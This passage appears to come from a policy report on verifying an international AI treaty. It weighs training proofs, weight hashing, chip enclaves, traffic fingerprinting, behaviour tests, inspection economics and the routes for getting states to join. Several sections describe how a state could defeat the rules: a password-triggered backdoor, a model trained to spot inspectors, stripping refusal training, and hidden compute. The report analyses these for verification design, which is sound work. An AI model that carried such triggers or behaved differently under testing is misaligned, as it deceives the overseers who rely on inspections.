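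Newer research has reduced the computing overhead of the checking. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed record that nobody can edit later, and replays a random sample of the updates. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, roughly 1/200 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma wanted to make scientific claims easier to trust, and their fast version assumes that a cheating trainer cannot copy or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be fair for a university laboratory, but it is risky when the trainer is an intelligence agency.

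In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a fixed set of weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof of how well the model scores on chosen pieces of text. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The method does not check the training, because a cryptographic proof of the whole process would take too much computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations the method covers, and checking it took less than half a second. Leader could use a similar proof to show that a secret model strongly favours refusing a list of forbidden orders. The proof would not cover any order missing from the list, such as one that contained a password.

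### Confirming which model is in use

Leader could also pass an honest model through inspection and then deploy a different one. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would compute the hash of the approved weights, and the chips running the system would report the hash of the weights they had loaded. A mismatch would expose any retraining after the inspection. The check would not reveal whether the approved model already had a flaw, or what was running on other machines.

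A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so this method gives up little secrecy. But it requires chips that their owner cannot tamper with. Some chips have a sealed area for this purpose, called a trusted execution environment. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the one on NVIDIA's H100 relies on secret keys installed in the chip at the factory. A Chinese inspector would therefore have to trust an American company's product. Ansari also notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways into an older Intel version, and that the feature did not yet work across the large groups of chips that frontier training needs.

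*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need chips that both sides trust. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic, and simple optical splitters would let the owner confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility to be checked. If a state misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

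Rare violations are much harder to catch. If the state misreported only 0.001% of its records, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 3% chance of catching it, and inspectors would need about 320,000 checks to get back to 96%. The design also assumes that someone guards the building against hidden transmitters.

Electrical measurements might reveal less than either method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current a chip draws to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. The measurements came from an NVIDIA H200, so they don't show whether the method would work in a full data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

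All these methods suit large civilian data centres better than weapons. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. A navy cannot follow that advice for a system on a warship.

### Testing behaviour

The most direct check is to give a system forbidden orders and count how often it refuses, which inspectors can do if they can send it messages. They can also check for hidden bias by giving it the same orders with the countries' names swapped, though a small bias takes many tests to detect. If a system refused 5% of orders that would help one country and 6.7% of orders that would help the other, inspectors would need about 3,000 orders per country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

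A hidden password is far harder to find. A password of ten random letters and digits has about 3.7 million billion possible values, and an inspector testing a million a second would need more than a century to try them all.

Tests of propensity have a more general weakness. Inspectors who see a model design a working virus know that it can, but if it refuses, they know only what it did on that occasion. If it refused all of 3,000 forbidden orders, they could be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 0.1% of similar orders, provided that it behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

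That condition is hard to check, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that evaluations could not yet assess how a model tends to behave. If a model can tell tests from real work, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real work. A model that always suspected it was being tested might behave equally well in both.

A government could also teach a model to recognise inspectors. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Inspectors could respond by mixing their orders into a system's ordinary work, but this would require access to live government systems. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats testing before deployment as only one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring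 and investigation would require Leader to show Follower even more. Monitoring is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

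### Why a state can defeat its own specification

Developers normally protect a model from outsiders, who have to trick it with prompts or work on a stolen or published copy. A government that wants to defeat the common core has the original weights, the training code and the engineers who built the model.

Removing the refusals from a current model would take little computing power. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can easily undo the usual training methods. Defences built for attackers with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model would help against a criminal group with a stolen copy. A state willing to use more than 100% can ignore them, because it can train a new model without the core, and nothing in the first model's weights can prevent that.

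The need for secrecy limits such a state, so Scher and Thiergart think the 1% figure may still be relevant if monitoring is good. Suppose the original model took 100,000 chips 100 days to train. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would need 1,000 days to repeat the work. With 1,000 hidden chips, it could do only 1% of the original computation in 100 days, and a defence built for that level of attack might hold. But if better algorithms halved the required computation every year, after three years the 10,000 chips could repeat the work in 125 days.

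Inspectors may fail to find a hidden data centre with as many as 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concluded that as violations came to need less computation, the search for hidden computing capacity would be the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

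Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In 2024, around ten chips could run some of the best models, so a ministry could keep an unrestricted copy in a basement. The most promising answer is probably to keep the weights inside a few monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop even the government that owns them from taking the weights out.

People may be able to tell inspectors about violations that technical checks miss. An engineer could report having trained a password into a model, for example, or an official could report having used the copy in the basement. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but the RAND paper warns that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A hidden password might require only a few loyal engineers, so these methods could fail to uncover it.

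### How the estimates have changed since 2024

| Task | Scher and Thiergart's view in 2024 | Research from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Possible at once, given access | Ansari: deployable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | High feasibility, under 1 year | *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: fairly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Showing that the trained, tested and deployed models match | Medium, 1–4 years | Ansari: chip security good enough for a treaty still needs research |
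| Proving how a model was trained | Trusted data centre might take years | Liu and Sharma: works on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Training in the shared rules | Medium, 1–100? years | Taylor and colleagues: misbehaviour is becoming harder to catch |

The method in the third row is closer to ordinary commercial use than to use in a treaty. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that providers could prove which model produced an answer within two to three years if a regulator required it. The necessary hardware is already on sale, but Google's and Amazon's main services do not offer users this proof, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not document offering it.

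A treaty between rivals needs stronger security, and Ansari concludes that the tools such treaties need most are the least mature. In April 2026, Ansari estimated that these tools would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to install widely enough, which would put them in general use between late 2031 and early 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but factories still have to make the chips, and data centres have to replace their old ones.

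Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how frontier AI is developed. This is more plausible for a regulated company than for a government guarding its own secrets. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on published rules, inspectors and informants. Ansari suggests judging technical verification tools by the standard of nuclear inspections, where cheating should leave traces but need not be impossible.

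### Promises about the next model

Inspections can at best establish what Leader's systems do now. Follower must also decide whether Leader will keep its word once its AI is far more powerful. Patell and Guest consider two ways a state can make such a promise credible. It can send a costly signal or give a "foreclosure guarantee", which removes the option of breaking the promise.

With some signals, a state loses something only if it breaks its word, as when it stakes its reputation. With others, it loses the same amount whatever it does later, either all at once or in stages. A state can also give something up at the start and recover it by keeping its promise.

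Other states can infer little about a state's intentions from its fixed costs. Suppose that Leader would lose 50 in a war. A restrained Leader would spend up to 50 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive Leader also expects to gain 200 by dominating Follower later, so it would spend up to 250 and could copy any signal the restrained one sent. The money Leader spends on training the common core into its systems is a fixed cost of this kind.

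A deposit would be more convincing. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. In the example, the chips would have to be worth more than 200 to deter an aggressive Leader, and Leader might still try to take them back by force.

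The deposit may also lose its effect over time. If AI made Leader much richer and stronger, chips that seem valuable today might seem trivial compared with what it could gain by dominating Follower. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is the risk that a government's intentions will change. Regular diplomacy helps a little with this, since it gives Follower fresh evidence of what Leader wants.

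A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems, because what Leader wanted would no longer matter. A perfectly reliable shared specification would come close to such a guarantee. But Follower would have to be sure that Leader had no secret systems, and making the guarantee last through each new generation of AI could lock in a mistake.

It would be safer to inspect every new model before it entered government service. People could still correct the rules, but inspectors would have to repeat their work for each model, within 30 days if the US Department of War kept to its target.

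### What partial assurance can achieve

Patell and Guest doubt that the United States could fully reassure a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But few rivals are likely to be that certain. Suppose Follower sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that Leader would get it if so, and a 50% chance that Leader would then use it against Follower, which makes the overall risk 12.5%. If inspecting the specification led Follower to lower its estimate of the last chance to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to keep Follower from considering a preventive attack. The assurance would also only have to last until Follower caught up or the danger passed.

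Several weak checks can together deter cheating. In an earlier example, Follower would gain 30 from secretly training an oversized model and lose 100 if caught, so it would cheat whenever the chance of exposure was below 30%. A single check with a 15% chance of catching it would not be enough to deter it. Three such checks, if independent, would catch it about 39% of the time, so Follower would expect to lose more than it gained by cheating. The RAND paper recommends a similar approach, with six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

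### How much secrecy to give up for proof

Every inspection gives a rival a chance to learn something. An inspector with access to the weights might steal the model, and one who reads the prompts may learn what the government uses it for. Even a list of failed tests is dangerous, because an attacker can use it to work out how to break the system. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring inspectors who have to see a developer's code to live on site, with limited contact with home. They add that if AI is advancing quickly, what the inspectors have learned may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

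The test for joining shows how much exposure is worth accepting. Suppose stricter mutual inspections raise Follower's confidence in Leader, q, from 0.3 to 0.6, but also raise Follower's exposure, v, from 10 to 20.

| | Light inspections | Strict inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's expected benefits | 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 35 | 0.6 × 100 + 5 = 65 |
| Follower's expected costs | 0.1 × 300 + 10 = 40 | 0.1 × 300 + 20 = 50 |
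| Follower's decision | Refuse | Join |

At this level of confidence, Follower gains from joining if v is below 35. At 35, its costs also come to 65, so it has no reason to join. Each additional 0.1 of confidence would justify another 10 of exposure.

Leader gains less from restraining a weaker rival, so a 0.1 increase in its confidence that Follower will comply raises the exposure it would accept by only 4. With v at 20, Leader's costs are 50, but its benefits are only 45 even if it is certain that Follower will comply. It would therefore refuse the inspections that persuaded Follower to join. If Leader also counted a lower risk of war as a benefit, its side benefits would rise from 5 to 20, and it would join once its confidence passed 0.75.

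Leader would probably find it easier to reduce its exposure than to reach that level of confidence. Hashes, zero-knowledge proofs and current sensors reveal less than an inspector reading code. If such methods cut Leader's exposure to 12 and still gave it a confidence of 0.6, its benefits would be 44 and its costs 42, so it would join.

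## Getting states to join

Inspections that reveal little might persuade Leader to sign, but someone first has to write the rules and decide which states to invite. The drafters will probably write rules that suit themselves, and states that join later will have to accept those rules or renegotiate them.

### Four routes to a first agreement

The most direct way to cover the most capable systems is for the United States and China to agree first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, takes this approach in its draft treaty on superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), other countries would join later, but only members of an Executive Council could amend the agreement or carry out independent verification. The council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

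This route leaves out every other state. India or France could object that two governments had written the rules to protect their own lead and kept the power to change them. Some outsiders also have bargaining power. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that any agreement would have to deal with Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

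At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

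In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in a minute is arguably "involved", so a developer could not train a model to follow the agreement until the two governments had defined the word.

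Like-minded states could start instead, such as the 30 or more, mostly European, that signed the Finland–Norway call. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, observes that small clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members already agree on much. But if the United States and China stayed out, the members would be restraining systems that few other states fear. Both powers might also see the club as an attempt to regulate them from outside.

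A universal treaty, open to every state from the start, formally excludes no one and has the best claim to legitimacy. The objection is that it would be slow and probably shallow, especially if talks worked by consensus, as they do in Geneva. Because the United States rejects global governance of AI, the most capable systems might also remain outside the treaty even if most of the world signed it.

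The fourth route is to work through the few companies whose models most states use. If they all put the same clauses in their behaviour specifications, the rules could reach dozens of governments within months. But those governments would have no say in the rules, even where the models would refuse their own officials' requests. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a text to which states have consented has a better claim to legitimacy than one written by private companies, campaign groups or a single state. A company could also drop a clause when it next revises its specification. This route looks more useful for testing wording on civilian models than for settling what armies may do.

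The best way to get states to join depends on the rule. A limit on model size does little unless the two leading powers, the United States and China, both accept it, so they have to join from the start. A rule against helping anyone make biological weapons is useful even if some states stay out, because each system that refuses removes one source of help. Like-minded states or companies could adopt that rule without waiting for the two powers.

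### Treaty, executive agreement or joint statement

In international law, any written agreement that states intend to be legally binding is a treaty, whatever they call it. American law classifies such agreements by who must approve them.

| Form | Approval in the United States | Legally binds the state |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in the constitutional sense | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes |
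| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Yes |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | None, but it must stay within the president's existing powers | Yes |
| Non-binding text | None | No |

A treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate can be blocked by 34 senators if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving its supporters 19 short of the 67 they needed. A shared specification that restrained the armed forces would probably face at least as much opposition. In China, by contrast, ratification is unlikely to stop an agreement that the leadership wants.

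The second and third forms are called executive agreements. They are easier to make, but one that rests on the president's authority is also easy to undo. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Trump took the country out, Biden brought it back, and Trump took it out again.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also describe a text that does not legally bind states, but that their AI agents treat as if it did. Two presidents could sign a joint statement with the rules in an annex, and each government could then train its own AI systems to refuse actions that break them. Because the United States would take on no legal obligation, the president would not need the Senate's consent and could rely instead on the power to direct the executive branch, including how its AI systems behave.

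The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that a non-binding text can include detailed limits and inspections, but also that a new government can easily abandon it. The Obama administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments and did not submit it as a treaty. Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

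A version built into AI systems would have a more serious legitimacy problem, because it might restrain officials more tightly than most ratified treaties do without any legislature having voted for it. Senators could fairly complain that the president had got the effect of a treaty without a Senate vote. The administration could not easily keep the text from them either, since a law in force since 2023 requires it to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress.

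The president's authority over government agencies would not be enough to make private laboratories retrain their models, so the fifth clause of the sample core would probably need legislation. The text would also need its own rules of interpretation, because the Vienna Convention technically does not cover non-binding agreements, as Maas and Olasunkanmi note. It would be reasonable to start with a joint statement that covers only government systems, and ask Congress to approve the agreement before extending it to private ones.

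### What joining states could receive

Drafters can also make joining more attractive by increasing its side benefits, a. In the test for joining, Follower refuses when its confidence in Leader, q, is 0.3 and a is 5. If a rose to 15, Follower's total benefits would be 0.3 × 100 + 15 = 45, which exceeds its costs of 40, so it would join.

The fullest study of what those benefits could be comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, set out three options:

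- **Resources for developing AI**, such as computing power, data, training for engineers and information about methods. These give a state the most independence, but they could also help it build dangerous systems.
- **Access to finished models**, through subsidies, lower prices or openly published weights. This is cheaper, but of limited use where people lack reliable internet connections. At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost at least 20% of average income in low-income countries.
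- **A share of the money**, paid by companies out of very large profits, by governments through foreign aid, or through a global fund. Recipients could spend it on whatever they needed most, but companies and taxpayers would have the strongest reasons to resist.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could receive such benefits in return for joining a safety agreement. They compare this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

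Follower already has good models, so it would probably prefer chips to subscriptions. But with enough chips it could train the oversized model that the agreement forbids. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology may intensify a race by bringing the follower close enough to think it could win. Leader could instead rent out computing power over the internet, which would let it watch for large training runs and cut off access. But Follower would then depend on a service that its rival could end at any time.

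States are more likely to agree to share benefits when sharing also helps the giver. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit harms everyone. AI tools that find software flaws or detect disease outbreaks might be suitable for sharing for the same reason, though a tool that finds flaws can also help an attacker.

#### If the leader stops paying

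Dennis and colleagues point out that if a leading country stopped sharing benefits, the recipient might be worse off than if it had never received them, because it would have planned around them. The record of foreign aid is not encouraging. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 donors exceeded that in 2023.

Follower should therefore discount the promise. Suppose Leader offers the extra 10 in future payments, and Follower thinks they will arrive with probability r. Its expected benefits are then 30 + 5 + 10r, which exceed 40 only if r is above 0.5. A large offer from a government that Follower expects to default may be worth less than a small payment today.

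Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents could make promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable. This is the weakest part of their case, because an agent cannot make a government share benefits just by refusing orders. The agent would need control of the money or the computing power, and Leader could still retrain it.

Paying in instalments would be more reliable. Leader could make a payment each time Follower passed an inspection, and Follower's systems could stop applying the size limit if a payment was more than 60 days late. Neither side could then lose much more than one instalment before noticing that the other had broken the agreement. The treaty should also list the only grounds on which Leader may withhold payment. Otherwise Leader could use the money to influence Follower's vote at the United Nations or its choice of telephone equipment, the kind of coercion Dennis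 and colleagues fear.

### What a follower could offer a leader

Leader is harder to persuade. If its confidence in Follower is 0.5, it gains 0.5 × 40 = 20 from Follower's restraint but loses 40 by joining, so its side benefits must be above 20. Any help it gives Follower raises this threshold. If Leader loses 3 by providing the package worth 10 to Follower, it needs side benefits above 23.

A lower risk of war could provide much of the side benefits Leader needs. In an earlier example, accounting for Patell and Guest's argument about reassuring rivals raised those benefits to 20. That is not quite enough at this level of confidence, so Follower would have to add something.

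Trade could be one way to get states to join. According to Wu, China agreed at the September summit to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two governments also discussed American concerns about China's supply of rare earths. This shows that a state behind in AI can still have things the leader wants, although none of it was in exchange for an AI agreement.

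Follower could also accept closer inspection than Leader does. Side benefits of 15 give Follower a margin of 5, so it could accept 4 more in exposure and still join. If this raised Leader's confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, Leader's benefits would be 24 + 20 = 44. After paying 3 towards Follower's package, it would have 41, just above its costs. Both would then sign, each with a margin of 1, which a single suspicious inspection report could eliminate.

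One-sided inspections would be hard to defend in Follower's parliament or ruling party, particularly for a government that campaigns for equal sovereignty. Follower might accept them more readily if they expired after a few years, or if Leader paid it more while they lasted.

### Market access

Middle powers, meaning states with some economic weight but no frontier AI of their own, have less to offer but can restrict access to their markets. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that they could admit only AI agents that meet certain standards. *International AI Institutions* describes the wider strategy, sometimes called the Brussels Effect, in which one government's domestic rules change how companies behave elsewhere.

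Suppose the European Union let companies sell only AI agents trained on the common core. A foreign developer might find it cheaper to train one compliant model for the whole world than to maintain two. Some of the systems its home government bought would then already follow the rules, and that country's companies might press the government to join so that they could keep their European sales.

Making access to the European market conditional on following the rules would work much better for office software than for weapons, because the armed forces of the United States and China do not buy their AI in Europe. Developers could also make a separate European version, or stay out of Europe if the market was too small to justify the work. Europeans would then lose access to some of the best models, and the United States government might respond with tariffs. Market access is therefore most useful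 when a large group of buyers acts together and the rules cost developers little.

### Entry-into-force thresholds

A state that joins first may end up following the rules while others don't. Drafters can prevent this with an entry-into-force threshold, a condition that must be met before the treaty binds anyone. If the threshold requires the leading AI state to ratify, a state that is behind could ratify early and have no obligations until the leader had joined too.

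If a treaty needs a minimum level of participation to take effect, a state that joins late can gain a good deal of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions. When it refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

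A shared specification could use AI computing power in place of emissions. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also uses Epoch AI's data but measures electrical power, puts China's share at around 11%. The sums below are approximate because the units differ. They use 71% as the United States' share, although other American companies own part of the remaining 18%.

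| States that have joined | Combined share | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 29% | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The United States and one small state | About 71% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The United States and China | 82% | Met | Met | Not met |
| All except China | 89% | Met | Met | Not met |

A 50% threshold would not protect the United States from being bound by the rules while China stayed out. Even an 80% threshold could be met without China if enough other states joined. At 90%, the treaty could not take effect without both powers, but it would also need other states that held another 8%, and those states could demand concessions, as Russia did. If the aim is to include both powers, the treaty should require them by name.

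The parties would also have to decide whether to count computing power by owner or by location. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Malaysia would count as American by owner but Malaysian by location. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. On those figures, a treaty with a threshold just above 85% could not take effect without China. The shares will keep changing, so the treaty should specify one data source and one date, as the Kyoto Protocol did by using emissions from 1990.

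A treaty with a demanding threshold for entry into force may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several have not ratified. Leader and Follower could avoid a long wait by letting some clauses start early. The ban on helping with biological weapons could bind each state as soon as it joined, while the size limit would take effect only once both powers had joined.

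### A central institution or linked national bodies

An organisation will have to test the parties' systems and compare the results. The Finland–Norway call proposes exploring a new international institution for this kind of work, and MIRI's draft would create a technical body to update thresholds and standards. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call's demand for independent testing but would rather strengthen and connect national institutes.

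Komaitis's model is the Internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries manage the numbers that identify networks, and another body coordinates names and other identifiers. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the Internet in 1988, separate response teams appeared in different countries and industries, and a forum opened in 1990 for them to share what they learned. AI institutes could likewise agree on common methods, so that test results from London and Nairobi could be compared.

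National institutes could test models against the shared specification. Local testers are more likely to notice when a model behaves differently in their own language, as CAISI found DeepSeek did when it tested the model in Chinese and English. A government would also accept its own institute more easily than a foreign inspectorate, and the United States could take part without recognising a world authority over AI.

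The comparison with the Internet fails where the parties are rivals. Security teams usually all want to stop the same attack, but an institute in Follower may answer to a government that is hiding an oversized model. That institute could use the same test as everyone else and still report the results dishonestly. A network with no centre would also have nobody to settle disagreements between institutes about whether a model had passed. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet, so most national institutes would depend on a few companies for access to the models they were supposed to test.

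*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a middle course: a treaty requiring audits of AI development above a set amount of computing power, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. Rival states would find such a network more convincing if their institutes tested each other's systems. A small joint commission could choose the tests and hear disputes. Smaller states might still prefer a central institution, because few of them could afford an institute able to test a frontier model, and they would otherwise have to rely on whatever the United States and China chose to tell them.
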